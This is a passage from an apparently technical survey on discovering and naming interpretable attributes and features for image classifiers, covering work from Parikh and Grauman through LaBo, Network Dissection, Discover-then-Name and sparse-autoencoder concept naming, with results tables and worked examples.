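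These findings matter when people have to use the vocabulary themselves, for instance to describe a new species or to notice when a classifier has learned the wrong property. They don't predict which splits will improve a support vector machine's accuracy, because it doesn't benefit from a split having a name.

Lupyan and Zettersten's *Does vocabulary help structure the mind?* bears on the circularity of the 2016 score. It argues that words help create people's categories as well as label existing ones. If so, having a word for a split they now reject might help people learn to see it, and a score based on today's labels would miss this.

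The available words also depend on the language. Using data from 20 languages, Zettersten and Lupyan found that a colour's nameability in English correlated at 0.56 with its nameability in Cantonese, about zero with Yurakaré (Bolivia) and −0.19 with Umpila (Australia). A split that English-speaking workers can't name may therefore have an ordinary name in another language.

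## Vocabularies that start from words

A builder can also collect words first and then test whether a program can detect what they describe. This reverses the order of the systems that found a split and then looked for a name. Every candidate has a name from the start, but the property it describes may not be visible, or may not help separate the classes. A classifier may also detect something other than what the name describes.

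### Phrases from shopping sites

For *Automatic Attribute Discovery and Characterization from Noisy Web Data* (2010), Berg, Berg and Shih collected 37,795 pictures of shoes, handbags, earrings and ties from online shops, along with the sellers' descriptions. After removing very common words, they treated every string of up to four words that occurred more than 200 times in the descriptions as a possible attribute.

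For each string, a program trained a classifier to tell pictures whose descriptions contained the string apart from randomly chosen pictures whose descriptions did not. It then ranked the strings by their classifiers' average precision on new pictures, which Berg and colleagues called "visualness". Among the phrases for shoes, "front platform" scored 95% and "stiletto" 91%, while "pretty" scored 41% and "appeal" 40%.

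Sellers also use different words for the same thing, such as "peep-toe" and "open-toe". The program therefore went down the ranking and added a phrase to the vocabulary only if it gave enough information beyond what the earlier phrases gave. Otherwise, it grouped the phrase with the one it most resembled. Some of the groups were odd, such as the one that put "stiletto" with "sexy", "traction" and "fabulous". "Wedding" scored well because many wedding shoes have similar colours. A word with no visual meaning can thus enter the vocabulary because it goes with something visible, much as "smelly" can in Animals with Attributes.

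To check the ranking, Berg and colleagues took the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked phrases for each type of product. Ten online workers studied pictures whose descriptions included each phrase and pictures whose descriptions did not, then sorted new pictures into the two groups. The researchers counted a phrase as visual if it was in the half that workers sorted most accurately. These labels matched the program's ranking for 70% of the phrases for shoes, 80% for handbags and earrings, and 90% for ties, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Agreement would probably have been lower for phrases in the middle of the ranking, which the workers did not see.

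### Asking people what differs

People rarely write down what is obvious. Berg and colleagues note that the description of a black shoe is quite likely to leave out the word "black", since buyers can see the colour. Such omissions can keep a word from becoming a candidate. If "black" does become one, many black shoes will be among the classifier's negative examples and lower its score. The ranking therefore reflects both whether a property is visible and whether sellers mention it. Maji adds that captions exist only for some subjects and often describe nothing visual.

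In *SUN Attribute Database*, Patterson and Hays (2012) asked people directly to describe scenes. When workers described one scene at a time, they mentioned materials, surface properties, functions, layout and objects. Patterson and Hays then had workers compare one pair of scenes with another to find the properties that distinguish scenes. The researchers left out remarks about beauty, anything that came up in fewer than 1% of the comparisons, and objects, which others had already studied thoroughly. The final 102 attributes consisted of 38 materials, 11 surface properties, 36 functions, such as "camping", and 17 layout properties.

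Patterson and colleagues later tested how well these words separated 397 kinds of scene. They trained a classifier for each attribute and used the outputs to recognise the scene. The 102 outputs worked better than three of the four image descriptors they were computed from, but worse than the fourth. With ten training images per class, the workers' own labels gave 25% accuracy, compared with 15% for the best descriptor. The two figures come from different test images, but the gap suggests that the classifiers missed a lot of useful information in the words.

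Asking for differences makes obvious properties worth mentioning. Someone comparing a black shoe with a red one has a reason to write "black". It also favours properties that divide the collection. Maji, who asked workers for five differences between two images, points out that if a share *p* of the images has a property, the chance that exactly one image in a random pair has it is

2*p*(1 − *p*)

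The chance that exactly one image in a random pair has a given property is highest, at one half, when half the images have it. If only 1% have it, the chance is about 2%, so it takes about 50 pairs on average to find one where the property could come up.

How often people mention a difference can then serve as a rough ranking of its usefulness. For birds, Maji's workers most often mentioned beak size, followed by tail length or size. For aircraft, they most often mentioned rudder colour, followed by the number of wheels. Workers will never mention a property that every image shares. The word for it isn't needed to tell the existing classes apart, but it may be needed to describe a new class.

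People have to repeat that work for each new subject, so researchers also kept improving the methods that used existing text. *Automatic Attribute Discovery with Neural Activations* (Vittayakorn, Umeda and colleagues, 2016) judged words from the web by how a deep network responded to the images that came with them. *Automatic Discovery, Association Estimation and Learning of Semantic Attributes* (2017) selected words that discriminated between classes and covered a range of topics. Later, language models could produce a description for any class on request.

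### A vocabulary written by GPT-3

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduces LaBo, a classifier that uses only how well an image matches a set of written phrases. Nobody has to list the phrases or label images with them. The system works in four steps.

First, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class in response to prompts such as "describe what the axolotl looks like". Another language model cuts the sentences into short phrases, and a program deletes the class name.

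Second, CLIP scores every phrase against every training image. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, which OpenAI trained together on images and their captions. Each network produces a vector, and the vectors of a matching image and text should point in similar directions. The score is the dot product of the two vectors.

Third, the program selects phrases for each class, normally 50. From the candidates *S* for that class, it builds a set *C* by repeatedly adding the phrase that most increases

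α Σ_{c in C} D(c) + β Σ_{s in S} max_{c in C} φ(s, c)

The first sum rewards phrases that discriminate between classes. To calculate D(c), the program averages the phrase's score over the training images of each class, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. If p_y is the share for class *y*, then

D(c) = Σ_y p_y ln p_y

This is highest when one class has nearly all of the total. Here are three phrases with invented shares:

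| Phrase | Leopard | Dalmatian | Zebra | Gorilla | D(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rosette-shaped markings" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.94 |
| "Spotted" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.19 |
| "Furry" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.39 |

The formula ranks the rosettes above "spotted", although "spotted" separates four of the six pairs of animals and the rosettes separate only three. It therefore favours phrases that are almost another name for a single class, whereas much of the original appeal of attributes was that several classes could share them.

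The second sum rewards coverage. φ is the similarity between the text vectors of two phrases, and each candidate contributes its similarity to the nearest selected phrase. Once "black and white fur" is in the set, adding "black-and-white coat" barely increases the sum.

In the fourth step, the program trains a linear classifier on the scores of the selected phrases. For each class, the classifier starts with extra weight on the phrases that GPT-3 wrote for that class, which helps when there are few training images.

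### What LaBo gained and lost

Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with an ordinary linear classifier that used CLIP's image vectors directly. These are the average accuracies on 11 datasets, which included common objects, birds, skin tumours and satellite images:

| Training images per class | LaBo | Image vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4% | 51.7% |
| 4 | 72.1% | 72.3% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 81.5% |
| All | 85.7% | 87.4% |

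With one image per class, GPT-3's knowledge made up for the lack of examples. With all the training images, using only phrases lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on average, and by 3.7 points on the 200 bird species. This seems a small loss in exchange for a classifier that people can read.

However, the choice of phrases made little difference when training data was plentiful. Phrases drawn at random from GPT-3's candidates reached 85.1%, 0.6 points less than the selected ones. With one image per class, the difference was 3.8 points.

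Yang and colleagues also tested whether the phrases matched what CLIP detected. For each phrase, online workers looked at the ten images that CLIP had scored highest and marked those that the phrase described. On average, they marked 14.1% of the images for LaBo's phrases, compared with 22.5% for phrases chosen at random. Selecting for discrimination and coverage therefore made the phrases less accurate as names for what CLIP detected. Yang and colleagues suggest that the selection favours more specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match to images.

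This is unusually direct evidence of a conflict between usefulness and meaning, but the result was not consistent across datasets. On ImageNet, the selected phrases matched the images better than the random ones did. In some of the other datasets, low-resolution images also made the workers' task harder.

Some phrases did not describe anything visible. One of the three most heavily weighted phrases for a type of daisy was "named after the city of barberton", and one for the Arctic tern listed where it breeds.

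### Random words in place of descriptions

Roth, Kim and colleagues tested whether the content of such descriptions mattered in *Waffling around for Performance* (2023). They used a simpler method, in which CLIP classifies an image without further training by comparing it with a prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a waffle", and picking the closest. Earlier researchers had improved accuracy by adding GPT-3's descriptions to the prompts, as in "a waffle, which has a round shape", and averaging the scores over several descriptions.

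Roth and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random words, such as "foot loud", and random strings of characters. In another test, they kept the real descriptions but swapped them between classes. The averages over eight datasets were:

| Added to the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% |
| GPT-3's descriptions | 58.6% |
| Random words and characters | 58.6% |
| Another class's descriptions | 55.0% |

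Random words produced the same gain as real descriptions. With two other versions of CLIP, the real descriptions scored 0.2 and 0.6 points higher. Roth and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from averaging over several versions of the prompt.

CLIP made some use of the descriptions' meaning, since the wrong descriptions lowered accuracy, most of all on satellite images. But on the bird dataset, swapping the descriptions between species made no difference, so CLIP was apparently not using them to tell the species apart.

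Where a single general word such as "food" or "breed" applied to a whole dataset, adding it to every prompt was more useful and raised the average to 59.0%. The word can resolve an ambiguity, for example by showing that "boxer" means a dog and not an athlete.

So if such a program classifies a picture as a waffle and lists "a round shape" as a reason, its accuracy isn't evidence that it detected the shape. But every prompt in this experiment also contained the class name, which could account for most of the accuracy.

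Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, removed the class name and kept only the descriptions. Accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes fell from 59.5% to 15.5%. Random guessing would give 0.1%, so the descriptions contain visual information, but far less than the original accuracy suggested.

### How meaningless scores can still be useful

Random words can also work in a system like LaBo, which has no class names in its phrases. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers for 200 bird species on CLIP's scores for different sets of phrases. With 512 phrases, random words from the English vocabulary did as well as GPT-3's descriptions. With 64, the random words did much worse than the descriptions.

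The reason is that each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image vector. With enough different sums, a classifier can work out the original numbers. Suppose a vector has only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and x₁ happens to measure how spotted an animal is. Two meaningless phrases might have these scores:

"foot loud" = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂

"lamp seven" = 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂

If the classifier adds 0.8 times the first score to 0.6 times the second, it gets exactly x₁, so it can use the animal's spots even though neither phrase is about them. The seven-number descriptors of the 2011 system also allowed this.

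Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, prove a more general version. If a network's image vectors all lie in an *m*-dimensional subspace, *m* random scores can be enough to reconstruct them exactly. Each vector may contain many more than *m* numbers, so a fairly small set of meaningless scores can sometimes preserve everything the classifier needs.

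Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should test the concept scores directly instead of relying on the final classifier's accuracy. They are particularly concerned about systematic errors in the labels that image-text models produce. Random errors can cancel out, but if a model always assigns "sky" and "clouds" together, a classifier trained on its labels will learn to do the same.

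Using fewer phrases makes it harder to reconstruct the image vector, but it doesn't rule out every shortcut. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a test that replaced all the concepts in several systems with random phrases such as "bird pizza". One system still classified some images correctly from one or two of these phrases. Its training labels depended on each image's class, so a meaningless phrase could become a code for the class.

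### Thirty-two phrases for 200 birds

A small vocabulary, however, is a stricter test of whether words matter, and Yan and colleagues developed a way to find one. They asked GPT-3 which visual features distinguish each class and, for some datasets, which features distinguish the members of a group of similar classes. Earlier researchers had asked people for differences in the same way.

To select from the answers, the program first learns a small set of vectors that separate the classes and stay close to the region of CLIP's text vectors. It then replaces each vector with the nearest phrase that GPT-3 wrote. This step finds directions before naming them, but it takes the names from a fixed list.

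Yan and colleagues compared the result with the bird dataset's hand-listed attributes, using CLIP to score both:

| Number of phrases | Selected from GPT-3's answers | Hand-listed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31.7% | 12.6% |
| 16 | 48.6% | 26.4% |
| 32 | 60.3% | 28.7% |
| 312 | 65.2% | 52.6% |

The first 32 phrases gave most of the accuracy. The smaller hand-listed sets were weak baselines because the researchers chose them by how confident the annotators were rather than by how well they separated the species. The comparison at 312 is fairer because it uses the whole hand-made list, though the program could still choose its 312 phrases from a much larger pool.

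Besides being harder to read, a vocabulary that is too large can make retrieval worse. *Language-driven Fine-grained Retrieval* (2025), which describes a method for finding images of the same narrow category, reports better results with 128 attributes than with 512. In the larger vocabulary, descriptions with similar meanings became separate attributes.

The words also depend partly on chance. In an experiment in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), one language model generated concepts for the same 100 classes five times, and the resulting vocabularies overlapped only moderately. A property missing from one vocabulary may therefore still be useful.

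### Choosing words by looking at the images

A language model given only the name of a class can describe what the class usually looks like, but it has no information about the images in the dataset. Gare and colleagues give the example of strawberries in a collection of sketches. GPT-3 describes strawberries as red, but all the ones in the collection are colourless line drawings.

Their solution is to select phrases from a fixed pool by using the images. A program scores every phrase against labelled training images with CLIP, trains a linear classifier on the scores, and keeps the phrases with the highest weights for each class. It then assigns a new image to the class whose phrases match it best. Without class names in the prompts, accuracy on ImageNet was:

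| Phrases | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3's descriptions, as written | 15.5% |
| Five per class, selected from the same descriptions | 19.4% |
| Five per class, selected from two large attribute lists | 23.8% |
| All phrases from those lists, weighted for each class | 45.5% |

The first two rows use the same pool of phrases, so the gain in the second shows the benefit of selection. The larger gain in the last row is harder to interpret, because that row uses so many phrases that some of the accuracy could come from reconstructing the image vector.

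Gare and colleagues measured this effect in a separate experiment, training classifiers on 1,024 scores to compare real attributes with random strings. The random strings reached 65.4%, the real attributes 71.1%, and CLIP's image vectors 73.1%. Random strings therefore gave most of the accuracy, but real attributes added 5.7 points. On paintings, cartoons and other renditions, which the classifiers had not been trained on, real attributes added 9.4 points. Meaningful dimensions may therefore be especially helpful when images look different from the training data. All these tests used one small version of CLIP, and newer models may give different results.

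Other recent systems send the classifier's results back to the language model. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) prompts the model for new features that distinguish classes the system can't yet tell apart. Parikh and Grauman also searched for attributes to separate confused classes, but they needed an algorithm to propose each split and a person to name it.

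*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) describes a loop that gives the language model more detailed feedback. After each round, the model receives the weight of each feature, the classifier's mistakes, the effect of removing features, and any feature sets that have failed since the last improvement. It keeps the most heavily weighted features word for word and writes new ones. The new set replaces the old one only if it scores higher in cross-validation.

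This loop improves the vocabulary without anyone judging the words. But it keeps whatever raises the score, so it could keep a feature that works for a reason unrelated to its name. Checking the feature's values against human labels would show whether this had happened.

### Describing the difference between two sets of images

Programs can now also look at two sets of images and describe how they differ, as Patterson and Hays asked their workers to do. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) presents a system that describes whole collections of images and was also tested on this task. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, measured how well current open-weight models do this with pictures of vehicles, pedestrians and road signs.

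In one of their two most accurate approaches, a model that processes images and text looks at 20 pictures from each set and suggests ten differences. The other approach, which was about as accurate, captions the pictures first and compares the captions. The model does this three times with new samples. A second model then scores every picture in both sets against each suggestion. The program ranks the suggestions by the probability that a random picture from the first set scores higher than one from the second. A probability of 0.5 means the suggestion doesn't separate the sets at all.

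The ranking tests whether each phrase fits the images on both sides, which the 2011 system did not do. The test works only if the second model can recognise what the phrase describes.

A language model judged whether the suggestions matched the correct description. Its scores agreed with a person's for 80.3% of more than 1,000 suggestions on another benchmark. The results for the approach that compares the pictures directly were:

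| Source of the image sets | Top suggestion correct | Correct one in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 73% | 88% |
| Driving data, sorted by human labels | 56% | 78% |
| Driving data, sorted by CLIP | 64% | 80% |

These figures include half marks for partial matches. The sets sorted by human labels were the hardest, partly because they included differences that even people find hard to see, such as whether a stationary car has a driver inside.

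The researchers chose each difference in words before they collected the images, so every pair of sets had a correct description. The benchmark therefore measures how well a program recovers a known name, but not how many of the splits an algorithm finds have one. Applying the same method to the unnamed splits of earlier systems would help answer that question, especially if the test included random splits to show how often the program describes a difference that doesn't exist.

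When Truetsch and colleagues mixed the two sets until they were statistically identical, a simpler method with no separate ranking step still produced the original description in 35% of cases. The model had apparently detected two kinds of picture and described one of them, although both were equally common in each set.

A description can also be true but separate the sets poorly. Truetsch and colleagues compared pedestrians in parts of Singapore and Boston and found supporting evidence for all eight top suggestions. But one of them, "people in construction zones", scored only about 0.54, because most pedestrians in both cities were somewhere else.

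Rare differences remain the hardest to find. Accuracy stayed about the same until half the images in each set were unrelated to the difference, then fell quickly. No method was reliable when relevant images were very rare. In one of the driving datasets, only 42 of 784,444 labelled vehicles are ambulances.

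## Naming the features of deep networks

Deep networks gave researchers a new source of candidate attributes. A trained network has learned its own measurements, and researchers can work out what each one responds to instead of searching a fixed set of measurements for a split. As in Parikh and Grauman's 2011 work, an algorithm finds each candidate before it is named.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

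In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) named the units of image networks by comparing their responses with pixels that people had labelled. A unit is one filter in a layer, and its output is a coarse map of how strongly it responds at each position in the image. The labels came from Broden, which merges several datasets of outlined objects, parts, materials and textures, and adds colour names.

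For each unit, the program finds the level that its output exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It enlarges the map to the size of the image and marks everything above that level. It then compares the marked area *M* with the area *L* that people labelled with a concept, adding up over the images:

IoU = |*M* ∩ *L*| / |*M* ∪ *L*|

If this "intersection over union" is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept. If several concepts pass, the program keeps the highest-scoring one.

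A threshold of 0.04 is lenient for small things and strict for large ones. If the marked and labelled areas are equally large, only about 8% of the marked area has to fall on the concept. But if sky covers 20% of the pixels and a unit marks 0.5% of them, all in the sky, the score is 0.5/20 = 0.025 and the unit fails. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

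The labels were checked using a network that recognises 205 kinds of places. For each unit, online raters looked at the 15 image regions that activated it most strongly and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The raters first judged phrases that people had written for an earlier study, and a unit counted as interpretable if the raters agreed with its phrase. The last two columns cover only the interpretable units.

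| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrase fits (second group of raters) | Program's label fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

In the last layer, people could describe 76% of the units, and the program found a fitting label for 54% (about 138 of 256). The program did worst in the first layer, because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that units detect there. Like the 2016 meaningfulness score, the method gives a low score to any unit whose concept is missing from the labelled list.

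Another experiment by Bau and colleagues bears on whether useful dimensions are nameable. They replaced the 256 units of the last layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that later layers could undo exactly. The new dimensions therefore held the same information and supported the same accuracy, but they matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Unlike Parikh and Grauman's named and unnamed vocabularies, the two sets of dimensions were equal in size and information.

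Features can therefore be useful without being nameable at all, but usefulness and nameability need not conflict. Networks with more object detectors tended to be more accurate at recognising human actions, a task they had not been trained for. However, batch normalization, a training technique, greatly reduced the number of detectors while accuracy at recognising places rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%.

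### Discover-then-Name, step by step

Single units often respond to several unrelated things. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) therefore used a sparse autoencoder to separate CLIP's image vectors into a larger set of features, which they then named.

The autoencoder turns an image vector *a* into a much longer list of strengths zₖ, none of them negative, and tries to rebuild the vector from them:

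*â* = Σₖ zₖ pₖ

Here pₖ is the "dictionary vector" of feature *k*, the direction that the feature adds to the image vector. Training minimises

‖*â* − *a*‖² + λ Σₖ zₖ

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes nonzero strengths, so most of them are zero for any one image. Rao and colleagues trained the autoencoder without class labels on CC3M, a collection of about three million web images.

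The naming step relies on CLIP representing images and text in the same vector space. The program computes CLIP's text vector for each of the 20,000 most frequent English words, then gives each feature the word whose vector is closest in direction to pₖ, as measured by cosine similarity.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, with "striped" at (1, 0, 0) and "spotted" at (0, 1, 0). A feature at (0.28, 0.96, 0) has a similarity of 0.96 to "spotted" and gets that name. Another feature, at (0, 0.1, 0.995), points in a direction that neither word describes, but the program also names it "spotted" because its similarity is 0.1 to "spotted" and zero to "striped".

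In the last step, the program trains a linear classifier on the feature strengths, with a penalty that favors using few features. The features and their names stay the same for every task. For two versions of CLIP, the table compares this classifier with one trained directly on the image vectors. Places365 contains pictures of scenes, and the two CIFAR collections contain small pictures of 10 and 100 kinds of things.

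| Dataset | Smaller CLIP: vectors | Smaller CLIP: features | Larger CLIP: vectors | Larger CLIP: features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.3% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 79.5% |
| Places365 | 53.4% | 53.5% | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 87.6% | 96.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.3% | 67.5% | 83.1% | 82.1% |

LaBo, which starts from GPT-3's phrases, scored 68.9% and 78.9% on ImageNet with the same two networks.

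The largest loss in the table is 2.8 points. The classifier keeps every feature whether or not its name fits, so the figures correspond to the all-candidates accuracy of the 2011 study, and deleting the names would not change any prediction. Measuring how much accuracy is lost by requiring fitting names would mean removing the badly named features and retraining the classifier.

Rao and colleagues asked people to assess a sample of features with high, intermediate and low similarity to their assigned word. Participants judged whether the images that most activated a feature had something in common and, if so, whether the name described it. They saw less in common among the images when the feature was less similar to its word. Some features in the lowest group seemed to have no consistent meaning, while others had a clear meaning but the wrong name.

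Some names were wrong because the vocabulary has only single words. Two features both received the name "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When the researchers added those phrases to the vocabulary, each feature received the right name. When they removed the word "bridge" instead, the features were named "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge, respectively.

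The names were useful in one test. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures in which every land bird was on land and every water bird on water, so it could learn the background instead of the bird. They then kept only the features whose names concerned birds, a choice they could not have made from a list of numbers. Accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82.8% to 89.4%, and on water birds photographed on land it rose from 57.5% to 71.3%. Removing the bird features instead lowered overall accuracy to 60.8%.

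### What changed since the 2011 loop

| | Parikh and Grauman, 2011 | Discover-then-Name, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of candidates | a search for splits between confused classes | an autoencoder that rebuilds image vectors |
| Who names them | a person looking at a collage | a program looking for the nearest word |
| Who can refuse | the person, and a nameability model before that | nobody |
| Candidate with no good word | the system discards it and tries another | the system keeps it under the nearest word |
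| New set of classes | new splits and new names | a new classifier on the same features |

The most important difference is that the newer method can't refuse to name a feature. In 2011, an unnameable split reduced the system's accuracy by an amount the builder could measure. In the newer method, an unnameable feature doesn't reduce accuracy, but the vocabulary then contains words that don't describe their features, and a reader can't tell which they are. The similarity score could serve as a nameability model, since it was related to people's judgements, but someone would still have to choose the score below which a name is rejected.

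The naming program also uses no images and only compares one vector with another. Other systems name a feature from its behaviour. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes one that gives the feature's most strongly activating images to a model that processes images and text, and prompts it to summarise what they share. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) names each feature by the words that activate it most, out of a list of 98,619, and reports that words and images match well for most features. Even a good match can fail to capture what a feature represents. One feature responded to British currency, buildings and food, but its top words were mostly the names of cities.

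### How many features get an accurate name

Estimates range from under 1% to more than a third, mainly because the studies test different things.

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) puts the refusal back. It accepts a name from the nearest-word method only if the similarity is above 0.42, the best word is at least twice as similar as the second best, and no other word has a better claim to the feature. These are the numbers of features that passed for three of the autoencoders tested, at three dictionary sizes:

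| Autoencoder | 6,144 features | 12,288 features | 24,576 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, weakest sparsity penalty | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| TopK, 64 features active at once | 238 | 232 | 238 |
| Matryoshka, trained in nested groups | 140 | 132 | 121 |

The best result at the smallest size is 238 of 6,144, or 3.9%. Quadrupling the number of features added no names.

These counts are probably too low. The vocabulary includes "blue", "bleu" and "blau", so a perfect feature for blue would fail the second condition because three words fit it almost equally well. The cut-off of 0.42 is also somewhat arbitrary. Subtracting a constant offset from the word vectors first, as in the original method, lowered even the best similarities to about 0.15 to 0.2, although the features ranked in nearly the same order.

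A low count can also result from errors by the naming program. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) reports a test in which the correct names were known, because it treated the outlines of 40 labelled object parts, such as a car's side mirror, as the outputs of perfect features. CLIP-Dissect, a widely used naming program, named 15 of the 40 parts correctly (37.5%). For another 27.5%, it named the whole object, for example "car" instead of the mirror. A builder who relied on the program would have misjudged most of these features, even though all of them had names.

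The list of allowed names matters just as much. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) sampled 640 features in each of three settings, using DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, and SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. A feature got a name if the outlines of one kind of object covered at least half of its activity on two separate sets of images. Only 3, 11 and 50 features got names. The labels came from COCO, a dataset of everyday objects, so a feature for fur or stripes could not be named. Li concludes that the annotations cover too few features to be useful.

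Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested free descriptions instead of a fixed list. They divided each image into 16 squares and had one model caption every square. For each feature, a language model read the captions for five images that activated it strongly, along with the activation in each square, and described what the feature responds to. The language model then used the description to predict the activations in ten other images, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The average score over features ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of network, autoencoder and dataset, and was about zero when the captions were shuffled.

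A correlation of 0.43 means the best descriptions were partly right but missed a good deal. How much of the shortfall is due to the features themselves is hard to tell, because a caption such as "brown texture" may leave out exactly what a feature detects. People scored lower than the program on the two features where Chiaburu and colleagues compared them. On "branches", 16 participants averaged 0.51 and the program scored 0.66; on "water", the scores were 0.63 and 0.88.

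Researchers can also start with the words and look for matching features. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) took the hand-listed bird attributes and searched for features active on the images that had each attribute. They measured agreement by the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls if a feature misses images with the attribute or responds to images without it.

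Groups of up to three features consistently matched the attributes better than single features did. Suppose 90 images show a striped belly, and each of three features responds to a different 30 of them and to nothing else. Each feature alone has an F1 of 0.5, but together they cover all 90 images and score 1. Someone naming the features one at a time could easily miss "striped belly". Even the groups scored well below a classifier trained on the labels, so CLIP's vectors held information about the attributes that the features did not isolate.

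Klotz and colleagues also tested whether the matched features responded to the attribute itself. They used an image generator to change one attribute in a photograph, such as a plain belly to a striped one, and checked whether the right features switched on or off. For one type of autoencoder, larger dictionaries matched the bird labels better but failed this test more often. The features in those dictionaries had probably learned properties that tend to occur with the attribute. Parikh and Grauman could have used such a test to find out whether a split named "long-neck" was related to necks.

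People sometimes fail to name a feature because they don't know a word for it. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) identifies 90 features in the 36th of DINOv2's 40 layers that each fully cover a group of classes in WordNet, a tree of word meanings. The groups include whales, warships and elasmobranchs (sharks and rays). Few online workers would write "elasmobranch", and *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) warns that evaluations by non-experts may favour simpler descriptions. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) separates features with no recognisable meaning from those with a consistent meaning that is hard to put into a single word.

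### Dropping what has no name

Researchers can discard every feature without a good name, as Parikh and Grauman did with splits. The remaining features are readable, and they are enough for tasks that need only a few reliable names, such as checking how particular features affect a classifier. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* uses named features to examine a classifier that labels faces as male or female, and finds that strengthening "bearded" pushes its answer towards male, while strengthening "blonde" pushes it towards female.

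Classification is more demanding, and a classifier limited to 140 of 6,144 features would probably lose much more accuracy than the classifiers in the Discover-then-Name table. Klotz and colleagues' result is another reason for caution, because a rule that judges features one at a time may discard every part of a property that people could have named as a whole.

Many systems keep all the features but display only the most important. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* gives an example in which the classifier recognises a bridegroom. The top five concepts contribute 9.48 to the score, and the other 2,643 appear only as a sum, 0.26. A small sum can hide large positive and negative contributions that cancel out. The five names are still informative. The largest contribution, 4.07, comes from "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet", so the classifier relies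 heavily on the bride to recognise the groom.

### Keeping an unnamed remainder

The second option is to keep the named concepts and add an unnamed part that makes up for what they miss, much as Fu had learned latent attributes alongside named ones. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a simple version. The program first trains a linear classifier on the named concepts alone and fixes it. It then trains a second predictor *r* on the network's full image vector to correct the remaining errors:

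score = *w* · c(*x*) + *b* + r(*x*)

Here c(*x*) lists how strongly each named concept is present in image *x*. Because the named part is fitted first and then kept fixed, the builder can switch *r* off and measure the accuracy of the named concepts alone. The difference in accuracy with and without *r* resembles the 2011 gap between named and all-candidates accuracy. However, it includes more than the value of unnamed properties, because *r* can also compensate for named concepts that the program detects badly.

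How much accuracy the remainder adds depends on how good the named concepts already are. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports only a minor average improvement on several datasets. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports a larger effect in a text model whose internal state is the sum of known concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. Without the remainder, the model's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 0.25, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. The model still had its unlabelled concepts, so the loss came only from removing what neither kind of concept captured.

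The objection is that the remainder may determine the predictions. Suppose "spotted" is the only relevant named concept, and for a photograph of a Dalmatian it adds 2.0 points to both "leopard" and "Dalmatian". If the remainder adds 0.3 to "leopard" and 0.9 to "Dalmatian", the program gives the right answer, but the explanation contains only "spotted", which fits both animals. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes this as a loss of faithfulness, meaning that the concepts no longer account for the whole prediction.

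A remainder also does little to help people correct the program. In a concept bottleneck, a person can correct a wrongly detected concept and see whether the answer improves. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* finds that adding the remainder did not significantly affect how quickly such corrections raised accuracy. This makes sense because correcting "spotted" to "striped" doesn't change r(*x*), which still depends on the original image.

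Forcing everything into concepts isn't a good answer either. The text model's builders tried removing its remainder but then put it back. Without the remainder, concepts accounted for 100% of the model's internal state only because nothing else was left to count.

### Teaching people the concept

People may be able to learn a feature even if they have no word for it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested this with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. It learned without human games, so some of its concepts might be new to people. The researchers extracted such concepts from the network and selected positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters studied the positions, and all four became better at solving them.

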